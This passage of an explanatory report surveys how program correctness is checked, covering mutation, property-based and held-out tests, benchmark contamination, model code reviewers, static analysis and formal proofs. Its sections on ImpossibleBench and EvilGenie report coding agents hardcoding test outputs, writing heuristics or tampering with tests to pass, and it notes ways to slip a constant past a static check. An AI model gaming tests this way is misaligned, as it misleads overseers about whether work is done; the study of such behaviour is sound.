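One common rule replaces a minus sign with a plus sign. In program A, this can turn the count floor((n − 1)/3) into floor((n + 1)/3). The mutant is still right at n = 10, 100 and 1000, so a suite with only those inputs accepts it and needs another test. If the tester adds n = 11, where the mutant returns 45 instead of 33, the new test rejects the mutant but not program C, which is right at n = 11. Adding n = 9 instead would have caught both.

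Mutation testing is most useful against small slips like these. It is less useful against programs based on a misunderstanding of the problem, because the mutants are all made from a correct solution. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* finds that the standard rules of two popular tools produce only 10 of 23 listed types of programming error. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program. No test can reject these, and no general method can identify them all.

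Yu and colleagues use a language model to write more realistic mutants. They first add tests that run the code affected by a fix, and loosen any tests that depend on how the original fix was written. A model then writes wrong versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the original fix, and another step writes tests to reject those that do. If the models vote that a version is equivalent but it fails the tests, the tests are probably too strict, and a model loosens them. The method looks for tests that are too weak as well as tests that are too strict, but it relies on the models to identify which versions are equivalent.

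### Testing without a reference answer

A property-based test checks a condition that every correct output must meet, usually on many random inputs. For a sorting program, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, including duplicates. Such a test catches a program that drops duplicates, even if nobody has worked out the expected output for any list.

The property has to be specific enough to rule out wrong answers. For example, the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below n never decreases as n grows, but testing for this wouldn't catch Program B, which always returns 233168, or Program C, whose error only adds a multiple of 3 one step too early.

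A metamorphic test compares a program's outputs on related inputs. When n increases by 1, the sum should grow by n if 3 or 5 divides n, and otherwise stay the same. Going from n = 9 to n = 10 should therefore add 9. B returns 233168 both times and C returns 23 both times, so both fail.

Metamorphic tests miss errors that affect both outputs in the same way. A program that always returns the right sum plus 1 would pass this test for every n. Checking one known value, f(1) = 0, would expose the error. That value and the rule for each step together determine f(n) for every n, but a test run checks the rule only at the values of n tested.

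## What do held-out inputs reveal that known tests do not?

A programmer or model that can see a test suite can write a program that passes it without solving the problem, by storing the expected output for each test. Adding more visible tests doesn't prevent this, but held-out inputs do, because the author can't store outputs for inputs they haven't seen.

Program B is right only at n = 1000. If a grader picks n at random between one and a billion, B has a one in a billion chance of passing. A program that stores the right outputs for a hundred known tests, and is wrong everywhere else, has a one in ten million chance. Program C, which stores no answers, is right on a random input two times out of three. One unseen input is therefore nearly always enough to expose stored answers, but it may take several to expose an ordinary bug and millions to expose a rare one.

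Visible tests can also expose C, but passing them is weaker evidence once the author has changed the code in response to them. If the author sees that C returns 23 at n = 9 instead of 14, they can correct the count or add a line that returns 14 when n is 9. Both new versions pass the visible test, and only a test on another multiple of 3 can distinguish them.

Hidden inputs also lose some of their value if an author can keep submitting programs. A program like C passes ten random tests about 1.7% of the time. If an agent submits 100 wrong programs that each have this chance independently, the probability that at least one passes is 83%.

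### The same problem with new inputs

The simplest held-out test keeps the problem and changes the input. *ProjectEuler+*, a collection of Project Euler puzzles on HackerRank, has hidden test cases and a time limit. For the first puzzle, a program reads the number of test cases and then a limit for each one. Santilli notes that his solution gives the original answer for a single test case with a limit of 1000. According to *List of 310 solved problems*, HackerRank often changes a puzzle's wording or its range of inputs. A wider range can also catch programs that are correct but too slow.

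Under this design, a program that only prints a constant fails, whether the model remembered the constant or worked it out in its reasoning trace. The placeholders described earlier worked similarly, since the program received the real values only when it ran. But a model can still recall a whole program, such as one of Santilli's published solutions to the HackerRank versions, and a faithful copy would pass on every input.

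Advent of Code, a yearly series of small programming puzzles, gives participants inputs that "vary by user", as it stated in a takedown notice (Advent of Code, 2024). Another participant's answer is therefore not much use, although their program may be. Eric Wastl, who makes the puzzles, asks participants not to publish their inputs.

These personal inputs aren't held out, because participants can read their own before writing any code. They submit only an answer, so their program needs to work only on that input and can rely on something that happens to be true of it. To test the program itself, a grader would have to run it on another participant's input.

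### A changed problem

Changing a problem can reveal that a model is recalling a whole program, because the recalled program no longer solves the problem. Karmakar et al. (2022) tested this in *Codex Hacks HackerRank* with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 111 of 115 Python problems from HackerRank on the first attempt and the other four within a few more attempts. The researchers then changed the goals of 20 problems whose goals were easy to change, and Codex failed 17. When they changed one problem from finding the sum of a set's elements to finding the product, Codex still wrote the program for the sum.

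They also removed information that a solver would need. With only the first sentence of a problem, Codex wrote a full working solution in 33 of 88 cases. One of these sentences mentioned only that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program to compute the average mark, which was the original task but could hardly be worked out from that sentence.

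Codex could generalise in other cases. It handled almost every combination of numbers the researchers tried in Fizz Buzz, a popular interview exercise about divisibility. But on a problem about binary operators, it got the original XOR version right and failed on NAND and XNOR.

In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) made harder changes and tested newer models. They changed 300 contest problems so that the original solution would fail. For example, they might raise the largest input from 2,000 to 200,000, which makes a method too slow if its running time grows with the square of the input. They kept 598 of 1,212 candidates after checking a new reference solution for each against a brute-force program. They tested the two newest models on 52 problems each.

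| Model | Original problems solved | Changed problems solved | Share of wrong programs that reused the old algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 12.8% |

Recall explains only part of these drops, because the changes usually made the problems harder too. Most of the wrong programs did not reuse the old algorithm. The share that did is uncertain, and the paper's figures for GPT-4o range from 19.7% to 42.3%.

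The results by year help separate recall from difficulty. On problems from 2020, GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the originals and 44.2% of the changed versions, a gap of 38.2 points. On problems from 2024, it solved 63.8% and 40.7%, a gap of 23.1 points. GPT-4o's training data ended in late 2023, so it had probably not seen solutions to the 2024 problems, and most of the smaller gap must come from the changed versions being harder. The 15-point difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate of how much familiarity helped on the oldest problems.

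Showing GPT-5.4 the original problem raised its score on the changed problems from 55.8% to 70.7%. But the share of its wrong programs that reused the old algorithm also rose, from 19.2% to 27.5%. A related solution can help a model solve a changed problem, but it can also lead the model to copy an algorithm that no longer works.

A changed problem still needs tests that catch wrong algorithms. In one variant, a program had to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The models' programs passed every functional test by taking the items with the best value per unit of weight first, but this rule doesn't always find the greatest total value. With a limit of 10, it would take an item of weight 6 and value 9, leaving no room for two items that each have weight 5 and value 7 and are worth 14 together.

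### Problems newer than the model

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, object that altered problems rely on the same reasoning patterns as the originals. They prefer new problems written by people, which a model can't have seen if its training data predates them.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from three coding contest sites and records each one's release date, so researchers can compare a model's results on problems released before and after its training cutoff. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), it typically runs each program on 20 to 100 hidden tests, so it combines new problems with held-out inputs.

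A lower score on problems from after a model's training cutoff suggests contamination, but the later problems may also be harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of functional programming, reports that GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its pass rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its scores stayed stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the later problems were harder, those scores should have dropped too, but they were already low and had less room to fall.

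*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for difficulty by comparing a model's drop in score at its cutoff with the drop, over the same dates, of models trained after all the problems were public. Those models could have seen every problem, so a drop in their scores mostly shows that later contests were harder. After this correction, one version of DeepSeek-V3 still had a drop of about 5 points on LiveCodeBench (interval −1 to 12). Similar or larger drops appeared at other dates, so the researchers did not count it as evidence of leakage.

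A date cutoff only works while new problems are being released. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that the latest release of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, so newer models may have trained on all 1,055 of its problems. Most tasks in the bug-fixing benchmarks that *BenchChecker* (2026) examines are older still. Instead of relying on dates, *BenchChecker* estimates which tasks each model has seen, and it reports that closed models do significantly worse on the tasks it classifies as unseen.

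MathArena also includes recent Project Euler problems. Models can write and run Python or C++ before they answer. The limit was 20 runs per problem in the 2025 paper and 200 later. Holmes and Schmitt analysed 3,840 of the models' attempts at problems 943 to 992, which came out between May 2025 and April 2026.

| Model | Puzzles covered | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 89.3% |
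| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 88.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 15.2% |

The models were not all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences in their success rates mean little. But an 89% success rate on such recent puzzles is hard to explain by recall, especially since the inexpensive models in the earlier study almost never recalled answers beyond the first few hundred puzzles.

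The models may still have recalled some answers. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, after most of the 50 puzzles, and many of their answers had already leaked. Santilli records that the answer to problem 949 took several months to appear in public, which was unusually long. The test conditions also differed, since ordinary models gave one answer without feedback, while some of the agent systems could submit several and were told whether each was right.

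A model can't recall the answer to a fresh puzzle, but the puzzle still requires only one number. Nobody runs the model's program on other inputs, so a program like C would count as a success.

How much we learn from that number depends on the puzzle. Problem 943 defines a sequence for each pair of numbers and asks for a total over tens of thousands of pairs. If a program computes this total, a mistake for any one pair would normally change the answer, so a single run checks many cases. Santilli wrote a simple program that passes the puzzle's three worked examples, but it would be far too slow for the 14-digit sequence length in the actual question. Still, the puzzle tests only one length, and the grader would accept a program that only prints the correct answer.

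### Inputs generated during the test

A grader can also generate new inputs whenever it runs a test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes generators for 44 kinds of task, from arithmetic on lists to Sudoku and logic puzzles. Each generator takes a random seed and settings such as puzzle size, and produces one instance. Other software then finds the valid solutions, so the grader can accept any of them.

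The researchers calculate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances. If a model's training data contained fewer than 10¹² of them, the chance that it included a particular new instance would be below one in a thousand. The model is therefore unlikely to be recalling the answer, and instances that leak are very easy to replace.

The number of instances can overstate their variety. BeyondBench includes the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves disks between three pegs, and tests many models with up to eight disks. Eight disks have only 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements, so there are about 43 million pairs of starting and final positions. Reaching 10¹⁵ instances would require changes that don't affect the puzzle, such as new labels. Srivastava and colleagues used the same seed, 42, in all their experiments so that others could reproduce them. If those instances became public, a later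 test would need a new seed.

New instances don't prevent a model from recalling a method either. Programs that solve Sudoku or the Tower of Hanoi are easy to find, and a model that has memorized one can use it on any instance. GPT-5's accuracy on the hard tasks fell from 71.8% with tools to 50.3% without them, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 69.9% to 22.3%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the models switch from reasoning in text to computing when appropriate.

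BeyondBench grades the model's answers, not its programs. A model could write a new program for each instance, and none would have to work on the next instance. To test a program, the grader would have to generate the inputs after the code is final.

### How often models fit code to visible tests

*ImpossibleBench* makes tests contradict the task to measure how often models fit their code to the tests. One task is to count the numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. There are two, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires an answer of three. The model has instructions to follow the description, but it can pass only by fitting its code to the test or interfering with the test.

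GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench-based tasks that had one altered test, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench. For the five models in the paper's overview, the rates ranged from 39% to 76%. Pass rates also depended heavily on the instructions. When the LiveCodeBench tasks had two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% with one prompt and 1% with another that told it to stop and report flawed tests.

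These rates apply when an honest solution can't pass, so they don't measure how often models fit code to tests on ordinary tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested three coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They gave the agents most of the tests and held out 30%, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests. A heuristic here is a program that uses some real method but can't solve the problem in general, such as one that computes small cases and always returns 0 for large ones.

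| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded test outputs | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Other unwanted behaviour | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |

In the other nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents hardcoded outputs in four, three and two of them, respectively. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the increase is understandable because some of these tests were nearly impossible to pass honestly.

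Across the 154 problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were attempts to game the tests and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed a special case. A failed held-out test shows that something is wrong with a program, but not whether its author fitted it to the visible tests.

The held-out tests also missed some wrong programs. On the problems with sound tests, six of Claude's heuristics passed all the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues had chosen the held-out tests at random from the same suite, so both sets had the same gaps. If nearly every large case in a suite has the answer 0, a program that always returns 0 for large inputs will probably also pass the held-out tests. Held-out tests can catch a program that stores particular outputs,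 but catching one that exploits a pattern in the whole suite requires inputs chosen in a different way.

Models that read the code were better detectors. On the problems with sound tests, two of the seven judges made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues found that the held-out tests added little to the judges' results. But they mainly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have missed wrong programs that no detector flagged.

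*ImpossibleBench* reports that models monitoring the agents' work detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger projects. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks, where the tests were sound. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores, though some cheating remained.

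### What held-out tests cost

An honest programmer can use visible tests to learn requirements that the description leaves out. If the tests are hidden, a program can fail because it doesn't meet a requirement the programmer was never given.

ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark, has provoked a debate about this. An agent gets a command-line program that it can run but not read, along with some documentation, and has to rebuild the program. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every hidden test. The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. The hidden tests cover two seqtk commands that the documentation doesn't mention, so an agent that rebuilt everything else perfectly would still fail.

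ProgramBench had acknowledged that such functions could be almost impossible to discover. The post suggests testing only behaviour that an agent could reasonably find, giving important tests more weight, or checking whether other software still works with the rebuilt program. It also suggests showing the agent some of the tests or their results, but the agent could then fit its program to them.

One commenter found that the original program failed 79 tests in one suite, about 10% of the total. The benchmark leaves those tests out of the score, but they raise doubts about how well the remaining tests were made. Another commenter proposed having a second model read both programs and look for an input on which they differ. That would produce new inputs for each program, but a difference would count as an error only if the agent could have known what the original does on that input.

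Hidden tests also have to be kept private. Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily verify results on a private benchmark, and that its owners may give some companies access but not others. New questions can also be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

Random inputs take much less work to produce, but someone first has to turn the puzzle into a general problem, choose a sensible range and write a trusted program to compute the expected outputs. HackerRank's versions of Project Euler puzzles stop at puzzle 254, although Project Euler has published hundreds more.

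Some tasks have only one input that matters. For example, a company may write a script to move its customer records into a new database, planning to run the script once and then delete it. If the script fails on altered copies of the records because of a date format that the real records never use, the failure may not matter. The company needs the right result only for the records it has, so even a script with hard-coded output would be acceptable if someone could verify that output independently.

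## Can reading the code catch what its outputs hide?

A program's code determines what it does on every input, including inputs no one has tried. A person, a language model or an analysis tool can search the code for errors that no test has exposed, and software can check a proof that the program is correct.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

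The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but METR did not tell them who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than with the tests alone. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

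A rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem, contained bugs, or broke unrelated code. In those cases the tests had accepted a wrong program. But the maintainers also rejected patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's coding standards, and these may have behaved correctly. The maintainers therefore considered less than half of the patches wrong.

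The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet later improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The tests rarely seemed to reject good patches. Maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's audit would suggest a much higher rate, but METR's sample was small and not random.

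A merge in ordinary practice is weaker evidence than a maintainer's decision in this study. Projects merged 83% of OpenAI Codex's proposed changes and 43% of Copilot's, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), but research cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that most AI-generated proposals get no human review.

### Models as code reviewers

In 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether models could tell correct programs from the counterfeits described earlier, which are wrong but pass a weak check. Half the programs in each set were correct, so guessing would score 50%. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 scored about 60%, largely because they accepted too many counterfeits. GPT-4 scored about 80%.

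The researchers also gave the models a program and an input, without the task description, and asked for the output. When the program was wrong on that input, the models other than GPT-4 often gave the output of a correct program. For program C at n = 9, this would mean answering 14 instead of 23. The models seem to have recognised what the program was supposed to do and predicted the intended output without following the code.

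Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite problem. The models they tested often rejected correct programs, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs labelled correct were actually correct.

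| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels also checked against the task | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of programs, but the newer models rejected far fewer correct programs, and many of their apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. For example, one program was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, although 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The program had passed its tests, and the benchmark counted it as correct.

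Farrag found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that had passed the stronger tests. Of those 424 programs, 135 had been rejected by at least one reviewer when the reviewers were asked for an explanation and a fix, and 77 of the 135 were defective. Some failed only at extreme values, such as integers too large for their type. Reading code can therefore expose errors that a test suite misses. How many such errors the reviewers missed is unknown, because Farrag mostly searched the programs they had rejected.

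The reviewers accepted only about 1% of the programs labelled buggy. If a program had a 0.4 probability of being correct before review, acceptance would raise that to 0.98, by Bayes' rule and the 3.7% false rejection rate. But every buggy program in this comparison had already failed a test suite, and most were correct solutions with a small change. The 1% rate may not apply to programs that pass their tests, or to a model's own plausible mistakes.

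Asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix had some benefits. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correctly rejected programs identified the planted error, and 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. The estimated reduction in false rejections from showing reviewers how the program performed on the task's examples was 1.5 percentage points before the final check of the labels, and smaller and uncertain afterwards.

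Being able to run code did not guarantee a better review. A coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra rejected 26 of 143 correct programs and accepted none of 157 buggy ones. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program it was supposed to review with its own fix and tested only that.

Results also differ between models and kinds of code. Farrag cites a test on hardware designs in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models as software judges, calls the approach promising but fragile because verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt.

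### Reviewers who know the answer

Reviewers often know the right answer, or at least that a program has passed its tests. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how this knowledge affects reviews of written reasoning. They had eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, look for errors in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

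GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions, and the researchers added no errors of their own. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two models labelled all of them, and the lead author then resolved the disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The reviewers averaged 0.637 when they saw no answer, 0.712 when they saw the true answer labelled as unverified, and 0.796 when the prompt said that this answer was correct.

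Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer. The share of these that reviewers flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to 3.0). This shows no sign of improvement, even though the prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer after a false step.

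A short program that compared only the answers would have beaten the average reviewer. It would have flagged the 83 of 107 flawed solutions that had wrong answers (0.776) and missed the other 24, whose answers were right. It would have passed all 130 sound solutions, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

To test the effect directly, the researchers changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they certified each solution's own wrong answer. This reduced the reviewers' flagging of errors by 0.659 (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711) compared with showing the true answer, and by 0.389 compared with showing no answer.

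In 177 cases, a reviewer who had not been given the answer identified exactly the first false step. The reviewers passed the solution in 98 of these cases when the prompt presented the solution's wrong answer as correct, and in two when the prompt gave the true answer.

The researchers also took 50 sound solutions and certified another model's wrong answer as correct. Flagging rose by 0.580, and in 83% of the new flags the reviewers blamed a step in the middle of the solution. They had faulted sound reasoning, apparently because its conclusion disagreed with the certified answer.

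These results show that a model reviewer that knows the answer tends to check the conclusion instead of the argument. This can be reasonable, since a reliable answer is good evidence about whether a solution contains an error, but it makes the reviewer look better at checking reasoning than it is. Stronger models did this too. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it wasn't given an answer, but only 19% when the prompt presented the wrong answer as correct.

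There is much less evidence about right answers with hidden errors than there is from the swaps. Most of those 24 errors did not affect the main argument, and only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of the two, the model had to count how many values in a list were below 14 and wrongly concluded that two of them were equal. The count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

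Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) examined this situation with simpler problems in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They introduced flaws into correctly solved school and contest mathematics problems while keeping a valid answer. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions.

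All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at noticing flaws in solutions that had the correct answer. GPT-5 gave a reduced grade to 51.6% of these flawed solutions, o1 to 25.2%, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, to 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

The researchers also tested 195 people on the easier problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions with valid answers, a much smaller gap than the models had. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more text when grading flawed solutions than when solving.

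In four models with downloadable weights, the researchers could replace the internal values that represented the valid answer with those for an answer one higher, without changing the rest of the solution. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the mistaken approvals, depending on the model, so the valid answer was one of the causes of those approvals.

Some of the flaws are debatable. In one example, a student has to split 60 vehicles into trucks and twice as many cars. The solution uses invented principles to justify its answer, but it also includes the fact that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra's decision to give it full marks is therefore easier to defend than it would seem from the solution being labeled flawed. People did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step, perhaps because they filled in the step themselves.

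Neither study used programs, and the evidence for code is mixed. Farrag cites one experiment in which telling two models that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. In another, five of six model reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches after seeing the official test results.

### What static analysis sees

A static analyser examines code without running it and has no expected answer to compare. It breaks the code into its parts and can follow a value from where the program creates it to where the program uses it. Consider this program for the first Project Euler puzzle:

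```python
def solve(n):
    # Add up the multiples of 3 or 5 below n
    total = sum(k for k in range(n) if k % 3 == 0 or k % 5 == 0)
    return 233168
```

The comment describes a real computation, but the program never uses the result. An analyser can report that the program never reads `total` and always returns a constant. Adikari and Herath relied on signs like these for their six classes.

A small change can defeat the check. If the last line is `return 233168 if total > 0 else 0`, the program uses `total` but still returns 233168 for every n above 3. A program can also assemble the constant from pieces or store it as encoded text. Better tools can catch some of these tricks, but no tool can decide for every program whether a computation affects the output.

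Comments in the code can be false. For example, a program might contain only `return 233168` and a comment saying that the value comes from the formula. A tool that ignores comments would still detect the constant, but a hurried reader may believe the comment. Farrag mentions research showing that superficial features can sway model judges, so a false comment might mislead them too. Adikari and Herath's analyser recognised some made-up values by comments that labelled them as made up, and a false comment would have removed that clue.

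A correct program may also need a large constant, such as 1,000,000,007, because many contest problems ask for an answer modulo that number. An analyser that rejected every large constant would reject these programs, so the lookup-table detector described earlier used a model to judge each case.

Ordinary analysis tools mostly look for poor style, likely bugs and security risks. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from the tool Pylint, though they often removed old ones too. Such warnings are little help in judging whether a program gives the right output.

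An analyser also can't detect the error in program C, because both floor(n/3) and floor((n − 1)/3) are sensible expressions. It would need a specification of what the program is supposed to compute to identify the right one.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification supplies that information as a specification written in logic. A precondition states which inputs are valid, and a postcondition states what must be true of the output. For f(n), the precondition could require that n is at least 1, and the postcondition could require that the output equals the sum of all positive multiples of 3 or 5 below n.

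The loop examines k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds k to a total if 3 or 5 divides it. Before it examines each k, the total equals the sum of the multiples of 3 or 5 below k. A statement like this, which is true before every step of a loop, is called a loop invariant. It is true at the start, when k is 1 and the total is 0, and each step keeps it true. The loop stops when k reaches n, so the total is then the sum of the multiples below n. This argument covers every valid n, as long as the numbers aren't too large for the machine.

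Software can check every step of such a proof. It would reject any proof that program C meets this specification, because C returns the wrong value at n = 9. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the postcondition required only a result of at least 0, programs A, B and C would all meet it. If the postcondition mistakenly included n in the sum, A would fail. The specification also doesn't limit running time, so the loop passes however slow it is.

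Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found many proofs that established very little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny checked basic properties, such as whether they would stop, but not whether their results were right.

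The researchers wrote a static check that takes under ten milliseconds and requires at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs passed. The check wrongly rejects a useful postcondition written directly in the program, such as "the result is twice x", and wrongly accepts a reference to a definition that is always true.

Their own system produced only programs that pass this check. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did on another. Inadequate specifications could explain some of these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. *AxDafny* (2026), which presents another system for writing verified programs, also runs ordinary tests on them.

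*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on each step of this work separately, using 1,006 contest problems. GPT-5.5 scored highest.

| Task | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 97.5% |
| Write the specification | 57.2% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

Specifications are hard for people to check too. Experts had reviewed the benchmark's specifications, but tests with deliberately wrong outputs showed that 60 were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list. Its specification did not rule out invalid negative positions, so it accepted wrong outputs such as −9 and −8.

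By October 2026, writing proofs was no longer the main obstacle. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated 1,007 problems from the benchmark into 1,325 theorems in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. Unlike the earlier models, which had one attempt, it could revise its proofs using Lean's feedback.

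Opus may have seen the benchmark's published proofs, but those were for a different verifier, and no Lean versions existed. This hardly matters for the program's correctness, because a valid proof is valid even if the model remembered it. More importantly, Opus received programs that contest judges had already accepted and specifications that experts had reviewed. Its success shows that a model can prove that correct programs meet good specifications, but writing a good specification for a new problem is a separate task.

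### Errors and costs compared with testing

The table compares these kinds of review with the test suites that Chambon and colleagues measured. The percentages come from different sets of programs, so they don't show which check is best.

| Check | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contest tests | 8.27% | 0.01% | usually seconds of computing |
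| About a hundred more tests per problem | 2.11% | 10.02% | usually seconds of computing |
| One model's verdict (Farrag) | 1.0% | 3.7% | one request to a model |
| Project maintainers (METR) | not measured | 32% of human patches already merged | an expert's time |
| Static search for constants | programs that compute a wrong value, like C | some with legitimate constants | often milliseconds |
| Lean proof (Serbanuta and colleagues) | those that a faulty specification allows | those for which nobody finds a proof | median $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per theorem |

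Tests take more work to write than to run, and a project can rerun them after every change, but people have to review each new patch from scratch. In Sun and colleagues' study, people needed about three minutes to solve or grade each school mathematics problem, at a cost of roughly 83 cents plus bonuses. Reviewing a patch to a large project takes far more knowledge. A proof also has to be checked again when the code changes, and someone may have to revise it.

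Review can add a lot to a test result if the reviewer and the tests make different mistakes. Suppose a program has a 0.89 probability of being correct after passing the original contest tests. It is then approved by a reviewer who accepts 80% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones, roughly as GPT-4 did on the counterfeits. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the probability rises to 0.97. However, this reviewer also rejects a fifth of the correct programs.

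False alarms matter more when most programs are correct. If reviewers checked 100 programs, ten of them buggy, at Farrag's final rates for verdicts alone, they would reject about ten buggy programs and three correct ones, so about a quarter of their rejections would be mistakes.

A specific objection is easier to check than a verdict with no explanation, because someone can run the program on the input in question. If a reviewer objected that program C wrongly includes n, one run at n = 9 would settle it. Farrag examined the rejected programs and confirmed 39 further defects. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer had already named the defect.
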